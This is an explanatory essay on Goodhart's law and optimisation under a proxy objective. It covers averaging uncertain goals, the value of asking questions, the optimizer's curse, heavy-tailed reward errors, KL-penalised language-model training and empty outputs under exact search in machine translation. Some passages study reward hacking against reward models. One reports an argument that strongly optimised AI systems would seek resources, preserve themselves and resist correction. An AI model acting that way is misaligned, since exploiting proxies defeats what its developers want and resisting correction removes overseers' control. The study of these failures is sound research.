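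Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that an optimiser may neglect the true objective even when it is one of the candidates. The optimiser weights each candidate's score by its probability and maximises the average, so it will sacrifice one objective if the others gain enough. Suppose the true objective has a probability of 40% and two others have 30% each. A plan that scores 0 on the true objective and 100 on both of the others averages 60, which beats a plan that scores 55 on all three. By Demski's rough analysis, the true objective is guaranteed some consideration only if its probability is above one half, though in practice plausible candidates should overlap enough to make the outcome better than this.

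If the 40% is correct, the first plan is still the better gamble. Demski's deeper objection is that the probabilities will not be correct. Averaging several roughly right objectives produces another roughly right objective, which strong optimisation may also break. *AISC team report* calls this a second-level Goodhart's law, because the average that an optimiser can compute is a proxy for the average under ideal probabilities. This objection succeeds because nobody can check the first premise outside toy problems. Without that premise, the average may be a better proxy than any single candidate, but it is still a proxy.

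A robot may also neglect the true objective because it is hard to optimise. Suppose an hour of work raises an easy objective by 1 point and a hard one by 0.1, and the hard one has an 80% probability of being the true one. An hour of work is then worth 0.08 points on average if spent on the hard objective and 0.2 if spent on the easy one, so the robot works only on the objective that is less likely to be right. Armstrong proposes rescaling the objectives, for instance so that the best achievable result on each counts as 1. If progress is steady, the hard objective then wins by 0.8 to 0.2. His claim that rescaling removes the problem, apart from some small distortions, seems too optimistic, because rescaling also sets how much a point on one objective is worth in points on another. If the easy objective really does offer ten times as much good, rescaling removes that difference from the comparison.

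### Diminishing returns

In the original example the hundredth turn on the left is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that n turns in the correct square earn 10√n points, so that 100 turns still earn 100 points but the first 25 already earn 50. Staying on the left is again worth 50.1 on average. Splitting the time is worth

$$0.501 \times 10\sqrt{50} + 0.499 \times 10\sqrt{49} \approx 70.4.$$

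The split now wins by 20 points, and no other division of the time does better. At the best division, an extra turn on either side would add about the same to the average. This point is close to halfway because the odds are close to even. If the left objective had a 90% chance of being right, the best plan would be 98 turns on the left and one on the right, which would gain only about 0.1 points over never crossing.

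Armstrong uses a milder curve, in which after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(1 + log n). Over an unlimited future, with later turns counting for less than earlier ones, the robot keeps returning to both squares as long as neither objective has zero probability. He thinks people fear Goodhart's law partly because they often discuss it using objectives without diminishing returns. Under such objectives, a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be as good as a world with both, when it would actually be worse.

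Diminishing returns do not refute the argument against stopping, however. Once the average accounts for them correctly, the plan that maximises it splits the time between the two goals. This gives the robot a reason to stop pursuing one goal after about 50 turns, but not to settle for a plan with a lower average.

Armstrong partly answered Demski's worry about weights by replying that a true objective needs a probability above one half only if it is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply when something important runs out, the average will usually protect it. Demski mentions that raising each candidate's score to the power of its probability and multiplying the results also gives this protection, because a plan that scores zero on any candidate then scores zero overall. Taking logarithms shows that this is equivalent to averaging the candidates after giving each logarithmic returns.

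All of this depends on knowing the shape of the curves. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that the shape may be hard to infer, and that objectives whose returns diminish slowly will probably dominate the average. In reply, Armstrong again suggested rescaling.

### Knowing only that the proxy fails

In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong asks how much an optimiser can gain from knowing only that its proxy fails when optimised too far. Let the true objective U be the proxy V plus an unknown error W. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors average to zero, so the expected value of U is V. The optimiser then maximises the proxy as though it were perfect.

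Now suppose it also knows that the plan with the highest proxy score, π\*, is truly worse than some default plan π₀. Because U = V + W, this means

$$W(\pi_0) - W(\pi^*) > V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_0).$$

The error must favour the default by more than the proxy favours π\*. At least half of the possible errors don't meet this condition. The remaining errors no longer average to zero, so the optimiser should maximise V plus their average instead of V alone.

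For example, suppose the default scores 0 on the proxy and every other plan scores more. Either every plan's true value is three times its proxy score, or every plan's true value is minus its proxy score, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Each plan's expected value then equals its proxy score, so the optimiser picks the plan with the highest score. If it learns that this plan is worse than the default, the true values must be minus the proxy scores. Every other plan is then also worse than the default, so the optimiser should keep to the default.

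This example works because the errors of all the plans are linked. One reader objected that if W could be any function, the optimiser would learn little about the other plans from finding out that one is bad, and would pick a different plan with a very high proxy score. Armstrong answered that "you can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

Another reader used an example to show that Goodhart's law is little help in deciding when to stop. The true objective is x + 2y and the proxy is x. At the start x is 2 and y is 10, so the true value is 22. Raising x to 10 lifts the true value to 30. But x and y share a budget of 20, so each further unit of x takes a unit from y, and the true value falls to 20 by the time x reaches 20. With a budget of 12 the true value would have fallen from the start, and with an unlimited budget it would never have fallen. Even someone who knew that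 the objective had this general form would need to know the budget and how much y matters to decide when to stop.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth instead suggests optimising a proxy until people notice that things are getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. Neth acknowledges that this may be hard to notice, since the effects can be delayed and other causes can produce the same decline.

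### Asking which goal is right

Armstrong's robot cannot learn anything about its objective, as Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on *When Goodharting is optimal*. Shah added that when a robot can learn, optimising the most likely objective or the average of the possible objectives as a fixed proxy is almost always worse than learning. Armstrong agreed. A robot that can learn therefore has the option of finding out more about its objective, besides continuing or stopping.

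The value of information is the expected value of the best decision after an answer, minus the expected value of the best decision now. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. For a question q with possible answers y, options a and true objective U, it is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

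If someone can tell the robot which square is correct before it moves, it will score 100 points instead of an expected 50.1. The answer is therefore worth 49.9 points, and the robot should ask if asking deducts fewer points than that. If asking deducts 10 points, for example, the robot ends up with 90. With the square-root returns, the answer is worth only 29.6 points, because splitting the time already secures much of the value. If the left objective had a probability of 99% and returns were linear, the answer would be worth 1 point. The answer is worth most when the two objectives are about equally likely and score the same actions very differently.

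An unreliable answer is worth less. If it is correct 80% of the time, following it earns an average of 80 points, so it is worth 29.9 points to the original robot. It is worth nothing to a robot that is already 90% sure of the left objective, because hearing "right" would lower that probability only to 69% and the robot would still go left. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) instead measures a question's usefulness by how much it reduces uncertainty about a person's goal. A question can reduce that uncertainty a lot even when no answer would change what the robot does.

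I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the decision maker is certain to update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best option. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that this guarantee does not extend to an agent that asks a question and must obey the answer. For example, a software assistant might be considering a hotel booking whose value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking and then obeying is worth 40.5 if the user's answer is always correct, but less than 40 if more than about 1.2% of answers are wrong. An assistant that may overrule the answer loses nothing on average by asking, but its user may not want it to have that freedom.

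A robot can ask which goal is right and keep acting while it waits for the answer. If the answer takes ten turns to arrive, a robot that waits in the centre would earn 90 points on average. One that goes left in the meantime would average about 94.5, since it earns 100 if left is correct and 89 if it has to cross. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) reaches a similar result for an agent that can either search for a missing requirement or ask a person. It finds that if the fee is small, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. Pausing makes sense when acting would prevent the robot from switching goals later. If a door locked behind the robot on the left, waiting in the centre would be worth 90 points and going left at once would be worth 50.1.

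In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the formula to decide when an agent should stop asking questions. At each step the agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and it acts once no question's value exceeds its penalty. They tested the rule with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, and report that it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

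The exceptions came when the penalty for asking a question was high. In a test that combined guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, Gemini averaged 5.01 points under the rule when the penalty was 0.05 points per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. When the penalty was 0.20, it averaged −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities the rule should do at least as well on average as asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated the value of asking. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less reliable for diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as many points as a correct animal guess.

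The value of asking also depends on whether the robot's list of candidate goals includes the right one. If the points are really in the centre square, the robot will still calculate that asking "left or right?" is worth 49.9 points, but the answer will gain it nothing. In the discussion under Demski's post, one reader argued that an uncertain AI system would ask for clarification whenever its plan scored very badly under a plausible objective. Demski replied that the system would give up only a limited amount to get answers. At some point it could not gather evidence that would separate the remaining candidates, and it would then put all its optimisation pressure on their average.

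## Picking the top scorer from a noisy list

An optimiser that can learn nothing more about its objective must still decide how hard to optimise its proxy. How far it can safely go depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, as a simple search shows. Someone picks the highest-scoring candidate from a list in which each candidate has a true value V and a score U = V + X, where X is an error. A longer list means more optimisation pressure. Whether it can also lead to a winner with a lower true value depends mostly on how common very large errors are.

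### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three investments are all truly worth 0, and an analyst's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 because it is the one with the most favourable error. With 30 investments, the highest estimate overstates the investment's value by about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

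The top scorer may still be the best choice. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values differ. When each option is worth 1 more than the next, the highest score overstates its option's value by 0.54 on average, yet it belongs to the best option 73% of the time. When the gap is 2, the overstatement is 0.21 and the best option wins 92% of the time. (A simulation error had made the overstatements in the original paper much too small, 0.22 and 0.05.)

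Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the analyst believed beforehand. If true values are normally distributed with mean m, and the errors are normal and independent of them, the expected value of a candidate with score U is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U] = m + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}\,(U-m).$$

If every score is equally noisy, this adjustment shrinks all of them by the same proportion, so the top scorer stays the same and only its estimated value changes. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten imaginary boxes of coins. The first box was accurately labelled 50. The other nine labels were the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest label was 60, but each of those nine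 boxes held 45 coins, so the first box was the best choice.

The adjustment requires the analyst to know how widely the true values and the errors vary. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that this is often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood.

### When value and error are both normal

The true values now vary as well. Value and error are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the score has variance 2. Because the two variances are equal, half of any given score is true value on average. The table gives averages over many lists.

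| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the winner's value from 1.8 to 2.7. Disappointment, the gap between the winner's score and its value, also rises from 1.8 to 2.7. Regret rises from about 0.7 to 1.1, because the best candidate's value increases more than the winner's. The winner's value keeps rising as the list grows, so neither growing disappointment nor growing regret is a reason to stop. Cost may be a reason, since the next hundredfold increase in candidates adds only 0.7 to the winner's value.

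Correlation between value and error doesn't create a turning point either, as long as the two are jointly normal. The expected value is then a linear function of the score, so the slope is the same at the top of the list as in the middle. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the slope is positive whenever the value varies more than the error. The slope can be negative if the error varies more and tends to be high when the value is low. Selection then does harm from the start, and a modest sample of candidates would be enough to detect this.

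### When extreme errors are common

Normal variables behave this way because their extreme values become rare very quickly. A normal variable that is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. A score of 10 is therefore much more likely to combine a value of 5 with an error of 5 than a value of 0 with an error of 10. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* contrasts this with distributions in which the higher a variable already is, the more likely it is to be at least one unit higher. A very high score then usually comes from one extreme part and one ordinary part, and the extreme part is usually the error if extreme errors are more common than extreme values.

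A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Power laws and the log-normal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose half the candidates on a list are good, with a value of 1, and the other half have a value of 0. Each candidate's score equals its value, except that one candidate in 1,000, whatever its quality, triggers a fault that adds at least 1,000 points. The sizes of these faults follow a power law, so a one-point difference in value almost never determines which faulty score is highest.

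| Candidates | Chance of at least one fault | Winner's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.50 |

Picking the top scorer from this list works best with ten candidates. A list that long almost certainly includes a good candidate, so adding more mainly increases the chance of a fault. With 10,000 candidates, the search does no better than picking one at random, although the winning score is enormous.

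Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both outcomes. They model optimisation as keeping only candidates whose score is at least t and letting t grow. The expected value of the remaining candidates falls back to the overall average if four conditions hold:

- The error X and the value V are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them alone is almost always responsible.
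- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor. Formally, for some p above 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero.

Conversely, the expected value grows without limit if X and V are independent, V has a finite average and no upper bound, and larger errors become rare so quickly that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero. Normal errors meet this last condition.

Exponential errors fit neither theorem, because that ratio settles at a constant between 0 and 1. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang analyse them in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, for goals spread evenly between 0 and 1. Past a certain threshold, stricter selection no longer changes the expected goal, so more search wastes effort but does no damage. By their formula, the expected goal stays at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at about 0.58 if the average error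 is 1.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a return to the average. As long as error and value are independent, selecting on the score is never worse than picking at random, because a candidate with a higher value needs less error in its favour to pass any threshold. Optimising past the turning point still loses the improvement already made and wastes the extra effort, which is a good reason to stop there if the turning point can be found.

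El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same problem using the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates. If the goal is evenly spread and the errors follow a power law, this correlation becomes negative and can fall to about −0.5. If the goal and the errors both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation tends to 1 as selection gets stricter, so the measure becomes a better guide.

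They also suggest a rough limit on selection. Let ρ be the correlation between measure and goal before any selection. Then nobody should select a smaller fraction of candidates than

$$\alpha \approx \sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the formula would allow selecting about the top half, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. Best-of-n selects roughly the top 1/n, so even a correlation of 0.99 would limit it to about seven candidates. This limit suits a bounded goal with power-law errors but is far too strict in other cases, and normally distributed errors don't require it at all. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, the formula would have stopped selection at about the top 1 in 256, but results on the goal began to worsen only near the top 1 in 4 million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave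 a robust criterion for early stopping as an open problem, partly because nobody can estimate the correlation ρ without measuring the goal.

### Why a KL penalty does not repair the problem

People who train a language model against a learned score often maximise the expected score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the original model's distribution (the reference distribution). The penalty is meant to keep the model close to the original, where the score is hoped to be reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. If scores under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero.

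The proof changes how often the original model produces outputs that score above some very high level t. It raises their total probability to c/t, for a fixed number c, and scales down everything else slightly. The rare outputs score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t increases.

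Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. When t is 1,000, 1% of the new model's outputs score above t. Its average score rises by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15. When t is 100,000, one output in 10,000 scores above t. The average still rises by about 15 points, but the divergence falls to 0.0024. If the scores had an exponential tail instead, the divergence would stay close to 10 however large t became.

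The altered model behaves like the original in nearly all its outputs, so if true value is light-tailed, its average true value stays near the original level while its average score rises sharply. These theorems do not require error and value to be independent, but they show only that such models exist, and training may not find one. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which might still raise the true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. In their toy model, raising the score without adding divergence means making the exploits more extreme while either making them rarer or letting the quality of responses fall. Once the average score is large, letting quality fall allows a much larger gain in score than making the exploits rarer.

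The penalty works when the tails are light. If error and value are both light-tailed and independent, and value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the best model grows without bound as β shrinks towards zero. Bounding the score also rules out the construction above, but it can introduce a new error if the goal itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

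Best-of-n is less exposed to this trick, because it cannot make a rare output much more likely without drawing many candidates. For scores whose tails are heavy but thinner than a power law, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the winning score by a power of log n. This limits how high the proxy score can climb, but the winner's true value can still fall back to the average.

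### When the error depends on the value

Except in the jointly normal case, every reassuring result so far for light-tailed errors has assumed that the error is independent of the true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that this assumption may be wrong, because more complicated plans probably vary more in value and are harder to evaluate.

Kwa and colleagues construct an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. Values are normal with variance 1. Mediocre candidates, with values between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other candidates have exact scores. A candidate with an exact score needs a value 10 standard deviations above the mean to score 10, but a mediocre candidate can reach 10 with an error of about 4.5 standard deviations, which is vastly more common. Almost all the top scorers are therefore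 mediocre. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected value of the top scorers tends to 0. The calculation gives 1, because mediocre candidates near the top of their range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. In either case, the expected value stops growing.

The result is worse when the least valuable candidates have the noisiest scores. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that if errors are normal but their spread depends on the true value, the winner's expected value approaches the true value with the widest error spread as the search gets longer. If that value is below average, a long enough search does worse on average than a random pick. This happened in some of their simulations, including one where the score ranked candidates well overall (rank accuracy 0.83).

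El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit. The error has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker where that value is lower, so comparing the average size of the errors in good and bad candidates would not reveal the difference.

When the error and the goal are dependent, a lighter-tailed error can be worse, contrary to the usual advice. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to its minimum of zero, and the goal falls towards zero faster when the error's tail is lighter.

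### Finding out which tail applies

The largest errors show what kind of tail the errors have, but any sample contains few of them. In the example with faulty scores, someone who checks 100 random candidates has a 90% chance of finding no faults and could reasonably conclude that the score is perfect. Each check also requires the candidate's true value, which may be hard or impossible to obtain.

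Kwa and colleagues therefore looked at how the scores were distributed. They tested two reward models, which are trained to score outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. One was based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous.

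Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the original model that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35. Doing so would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is fairly good evidence that the low-divergence exploit in their theorem was not available on Starling, at least to that search method. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because they tested only two, both small by current standards, and could examine only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

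Gao and colleagues found that true performance falls when small reward models are strongly optimised. This would not happen if the models' errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value. If so, evidence that the errors are light-tailed would not show that further optimisation is safe.

Estimates of tail shape are unreliable. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tail index, a number that is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones, on toxicity scores for text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise its index by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot estimate used only the top 5% of scores,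 or 100 data points. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 31,400 prompts, and a difference of 0.05 takes about 125,600.

Zhou's second problem was that the tail index depended on the scale of the scores. The toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1, and their tails looked heavy, with an index of 0.9 to 1.2. After a transformation that removes the limits at 0 and 1, the index was close to zero or slightly negative. But such a transformation keeps the candidates in the same order, so the top scorer doesn't change. The tail of the scores is therefore a doubtful guide to how good the top scorer will be. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) adds that even a heavy-tailed score can be harmless, provided the correct answers have the heavier tail. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) nevertheless bases its rule for choosing among sampled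 answers on an estimate of the reward's tail.

Gui and colleagues measured more directly how good the highest-ranked candidates are. They used public data in which 13 reward models had scored 32 answers to each prompt, across five kinds of task with checkable answers. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all six of them in code generation, the top eighth of answers by score was correct less often than the average answer. The size of the upper tail of the scores poorly predicted where choosing from fewer answers would help.

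Even a direct check covers only the list sizes it samples, so a winner that keeps improving up to 512 candidates could still be worse at 5,000. Gui and colleagues show that a defect in the top fraction δ of candidates has little effect until the list has about 1/δ candidates. They also simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. With the heaviest tails, the winner's value began to fall well before 512 candidates. With tails only slightly heavier than normal, it was still rising at 512, although their theorem shows that it must eventually return to the average.

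### An argument for limiting optimisation anyway

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from this kind of ignorance that developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI systems. A trained system never fully achieves its training objective, because its data, computing power and capacity to represent solutions are finite. The objective itself is only a proxy for what the developers want, which nobody can write down in full. Following El-Mhamdi and Hoang, they argue that optimisation stays useful only if these two gaps combined have a thinner tail than the goal. They consider this unlikely for human preferences, since the combined gap can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. Because nobody can express the goal formally, nobody can measure the tail or locate the turning point in advance.

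The argument also assumes that going too far would be irreversible. Maier and colleagues expect strongly optimised, autonomous systems to seek resources, preserve themselves and resist correction, because doing so helps with almost any objective. If going too far were reversible, developers could follow Neth's suggestion and optimise until they notice things getting worse.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that harmful optimisation is the plausible default. The theorems behind it cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing which family applies is not evidence for the worst one. If the errors are independent, the worst outcome under the theorems is a return to the average, so an outcome worse than the starting point requires a particular kind of dependence. Maier and colleagues have reasons to expect such dependence in autonomous systems, but those reasons come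 from their argument about resources and self-preservation, not from the mathematics of tails.

Their conclusion can still hold despite this objection if the possible loss is large enough, since a moderate chance of irreversible harm may outweigh the gains from further optimisation. But a developer still cannot use it to decide when to stop. Maier and colleagues suggest ending training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so it cannot optimise past a certain point. But if nobody can locate the turning point, a developer cannot tell whether a given margin is wide enough. Goldilocks' Law, which Marklund and colleagues proved, does not locate the turning point either.

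## Machine translation where exact search finds the empty sentence

In machine translation, researchers can measure the turning point by comparing a system's output with human translations. Around 2019 they found that translation systems had worked well partly because their search was too weak to find the outputs their objective ranked highest.

A neural translation model produces a translation one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence and the tokens so far. One of the tokens is an end marker, which finishes the translation. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

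$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

Here x is the source sentence and y_j is the jth token of the translation. Training makes the human translations in the model's data more probable. To translate a new sentence, the system searches for an output with a high probability. Probability is a proxy for the true objective, translation quality.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token translations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the system cannot check them all. Most systems use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial translations. At each step it extends each one with every possible token and keeps the most probable results. The search stops when the best one ends with the end marker. The number kept is the beam width, and a width of 1 is called greedy search. A wider beam usually finds a more probable output, and an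 unlimited beam would find the most probable one, so the width measures optimisation pressure.

*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives 4 to 10 as the typical beam widths in commercial systems. Translations often get worse beyond some width, which researchers call the beam search curse. In one English–German test in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quality peaked at a width of 10, and wider beams produced outputs that were too short. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) notes that the studies behind this finding covered few languages, most of them with plenty of training data.

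### What exact search found

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Once it is less probable than some complete translation, the search can discard it and all its continuations. The search uses the probability of the beam-search output as its initial threshold, follows one branch at a time, and raises the threshold whenever it finds a more probable complete translation. It also tries the end marker first at every step, which often raises the threshold early.

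Exact search is too slow for everyday use, but it finished on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German test set. The table compares it with ordinary search. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Most probable output missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
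| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Even a beam of 100 missed the most probable output for 53.6% of the sentences. The most probable output was the empty translation, just the end marker, for 51.8% of all the sentences and for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. A larger model scored better with beam search, at 31.7, but its most probable output was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

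Setting a minimum length did not solve the problem. When translations had to be at least about a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. Fixing the length exactly worked much better. On the 48% of sentences for which this slower search could be run, exact search scored 37.0 at the length of the beam-search output, the same as beam search itself, and 37.9 at the length of the human translation. Probability was therefore a reasonable guide among translations of the same length, and was unreliable mainly for comparing short translations with long ones.

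### Why the empty sentence wins

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, show how this happens with figures from their German–English model. The empty translation had an average log-probability of −9.41, or about 1 in 12,000. Each token of a human translation added about −0.51, multiplying the probability by about 0.6. A 20-token translation therefore scored about −10.2, lower than the empty one, even though no training example had an empty translation.

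A narrow beam avoids the empty translation by dropping the end marker at the first step, before the longer translations have become less probable than the empty one. At that step the end marker is ranked against all the words that could begin the sentence, and a token with a probability of 1 in 12,000 is unlikely to be among the top ten. With a beam of 512, the search keeps the end marker much more often, and about half of the outputs in Shi and colleagues' German–English tests were empty.

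Beam search thus acted as accidental early stopping. A width of about 10 reduced computation and also kept the search away from outputs that the objective scored too highly. The objective was misspecified because it favoured short outputs, and developers could not detect this from the probabilities alone. To choose a good width, they needed human translations to compare with the output.

Part of the fault lies in picking the most probable output. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Similarly, suppose a sentence has 20,000 good translations that share 99.99% of the probability equally, and the empty translation has the other 0.01%. Each good translation then has a probability of about 0.005%, so the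 empty one is the most probable, even though a random draw from the model would be good 9,999 times out of 10,000.

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue that even a perfectly trained model can have this problem if its training data contain a few errors. They imagine replacing some of the training examples, each with one of ten bad outputs. If a sentence has 20 equally likely translations, a bad output becomes the most probable only when more than a third of the examples are bad. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely abstracts, one bad example in a trillion is more than enough.

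### Tasks with one right answer

If the number of good answers matters this much, exact search should be safe when there is only one. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) tested models that inflect words, such as turning German *Bruder* into its genitive plural, *Brüder*. Across 90 languages, the most probable output of their Transformer, the type of network most translation systems use, was never empty. Its accuracy was 90.34% with greedy search and 90.37% with exact search.

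Forster and colleagues also tested a neural version of an older design, the hidden Markov model. Its most probable output was empty in 2% of cases overall, and in 81% for Zarma, a language with 56 training examples. They therefore left open whether translation models fail because sentences have many valid translations or because the models have too little training data.

Later evidence supports the first explanation, though it does not rule out the second. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained the same kind of Transformer to translate and to correct grammar, a task with fewer valid answers. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. The quality of grammar correction levelled off after a width of 10 but did not fall, so limiting the search there only saves time. The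 grammar model gave its most probable correction an average probability of about 40%, so a stray output could not easily score higher.

### Repairing the objective

One response to the empty translations is to correct the score and keep searching for the highest-scoring translation. The simplest correction, length normalisation, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the German–English example, the empty translation still scores −9.41 because it has only one token, while the 20-word translation now scores much higher, at about −0.51.

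Stahlberg and Byrne found that length normalisation prevented the collapse but did not make exact search worthwhile. On the same 48% of sentences, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below the 37.0 that an ordinary beam of 10 achieved without normalisation. Normalisation also corrects only length errors. Yoshida and colleagues note that when a model copies the source sentence instead of translating it, the copy is about the right length, so dividing by length does not penalise it.

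Shi and colleagues instead changed the training. Many translation models use label smoothing, which trains them to put slightly less than full probability on the correct token. This lowers the score of long translations, because the small reductions add up. Without label smoothing, the share of empty German–English outputs at a beam size of 512 fell from 52.5% to 43%.

A second change, giving sentences of each length their own end marker, worked better and cut the share of empty outputs from 52.5% to 2.5%. Training sentences normally all end with the same marker, and the researchers argue that this makes the marker too probable even at lengths where it never occurs. The outputs were still only 74% as long as the human translations, so some bias towards short outputs remained.

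### Choosing the translation that agrees with the rest

The other response is to stop looking for the most probable translation. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the model's probabilities are useful as a whole even when the most probable output is not. They drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence from their models. The empty translation appeared for between 3% and 33% of sentences, depending on the languages, and usually only once in the 1,000 samples.

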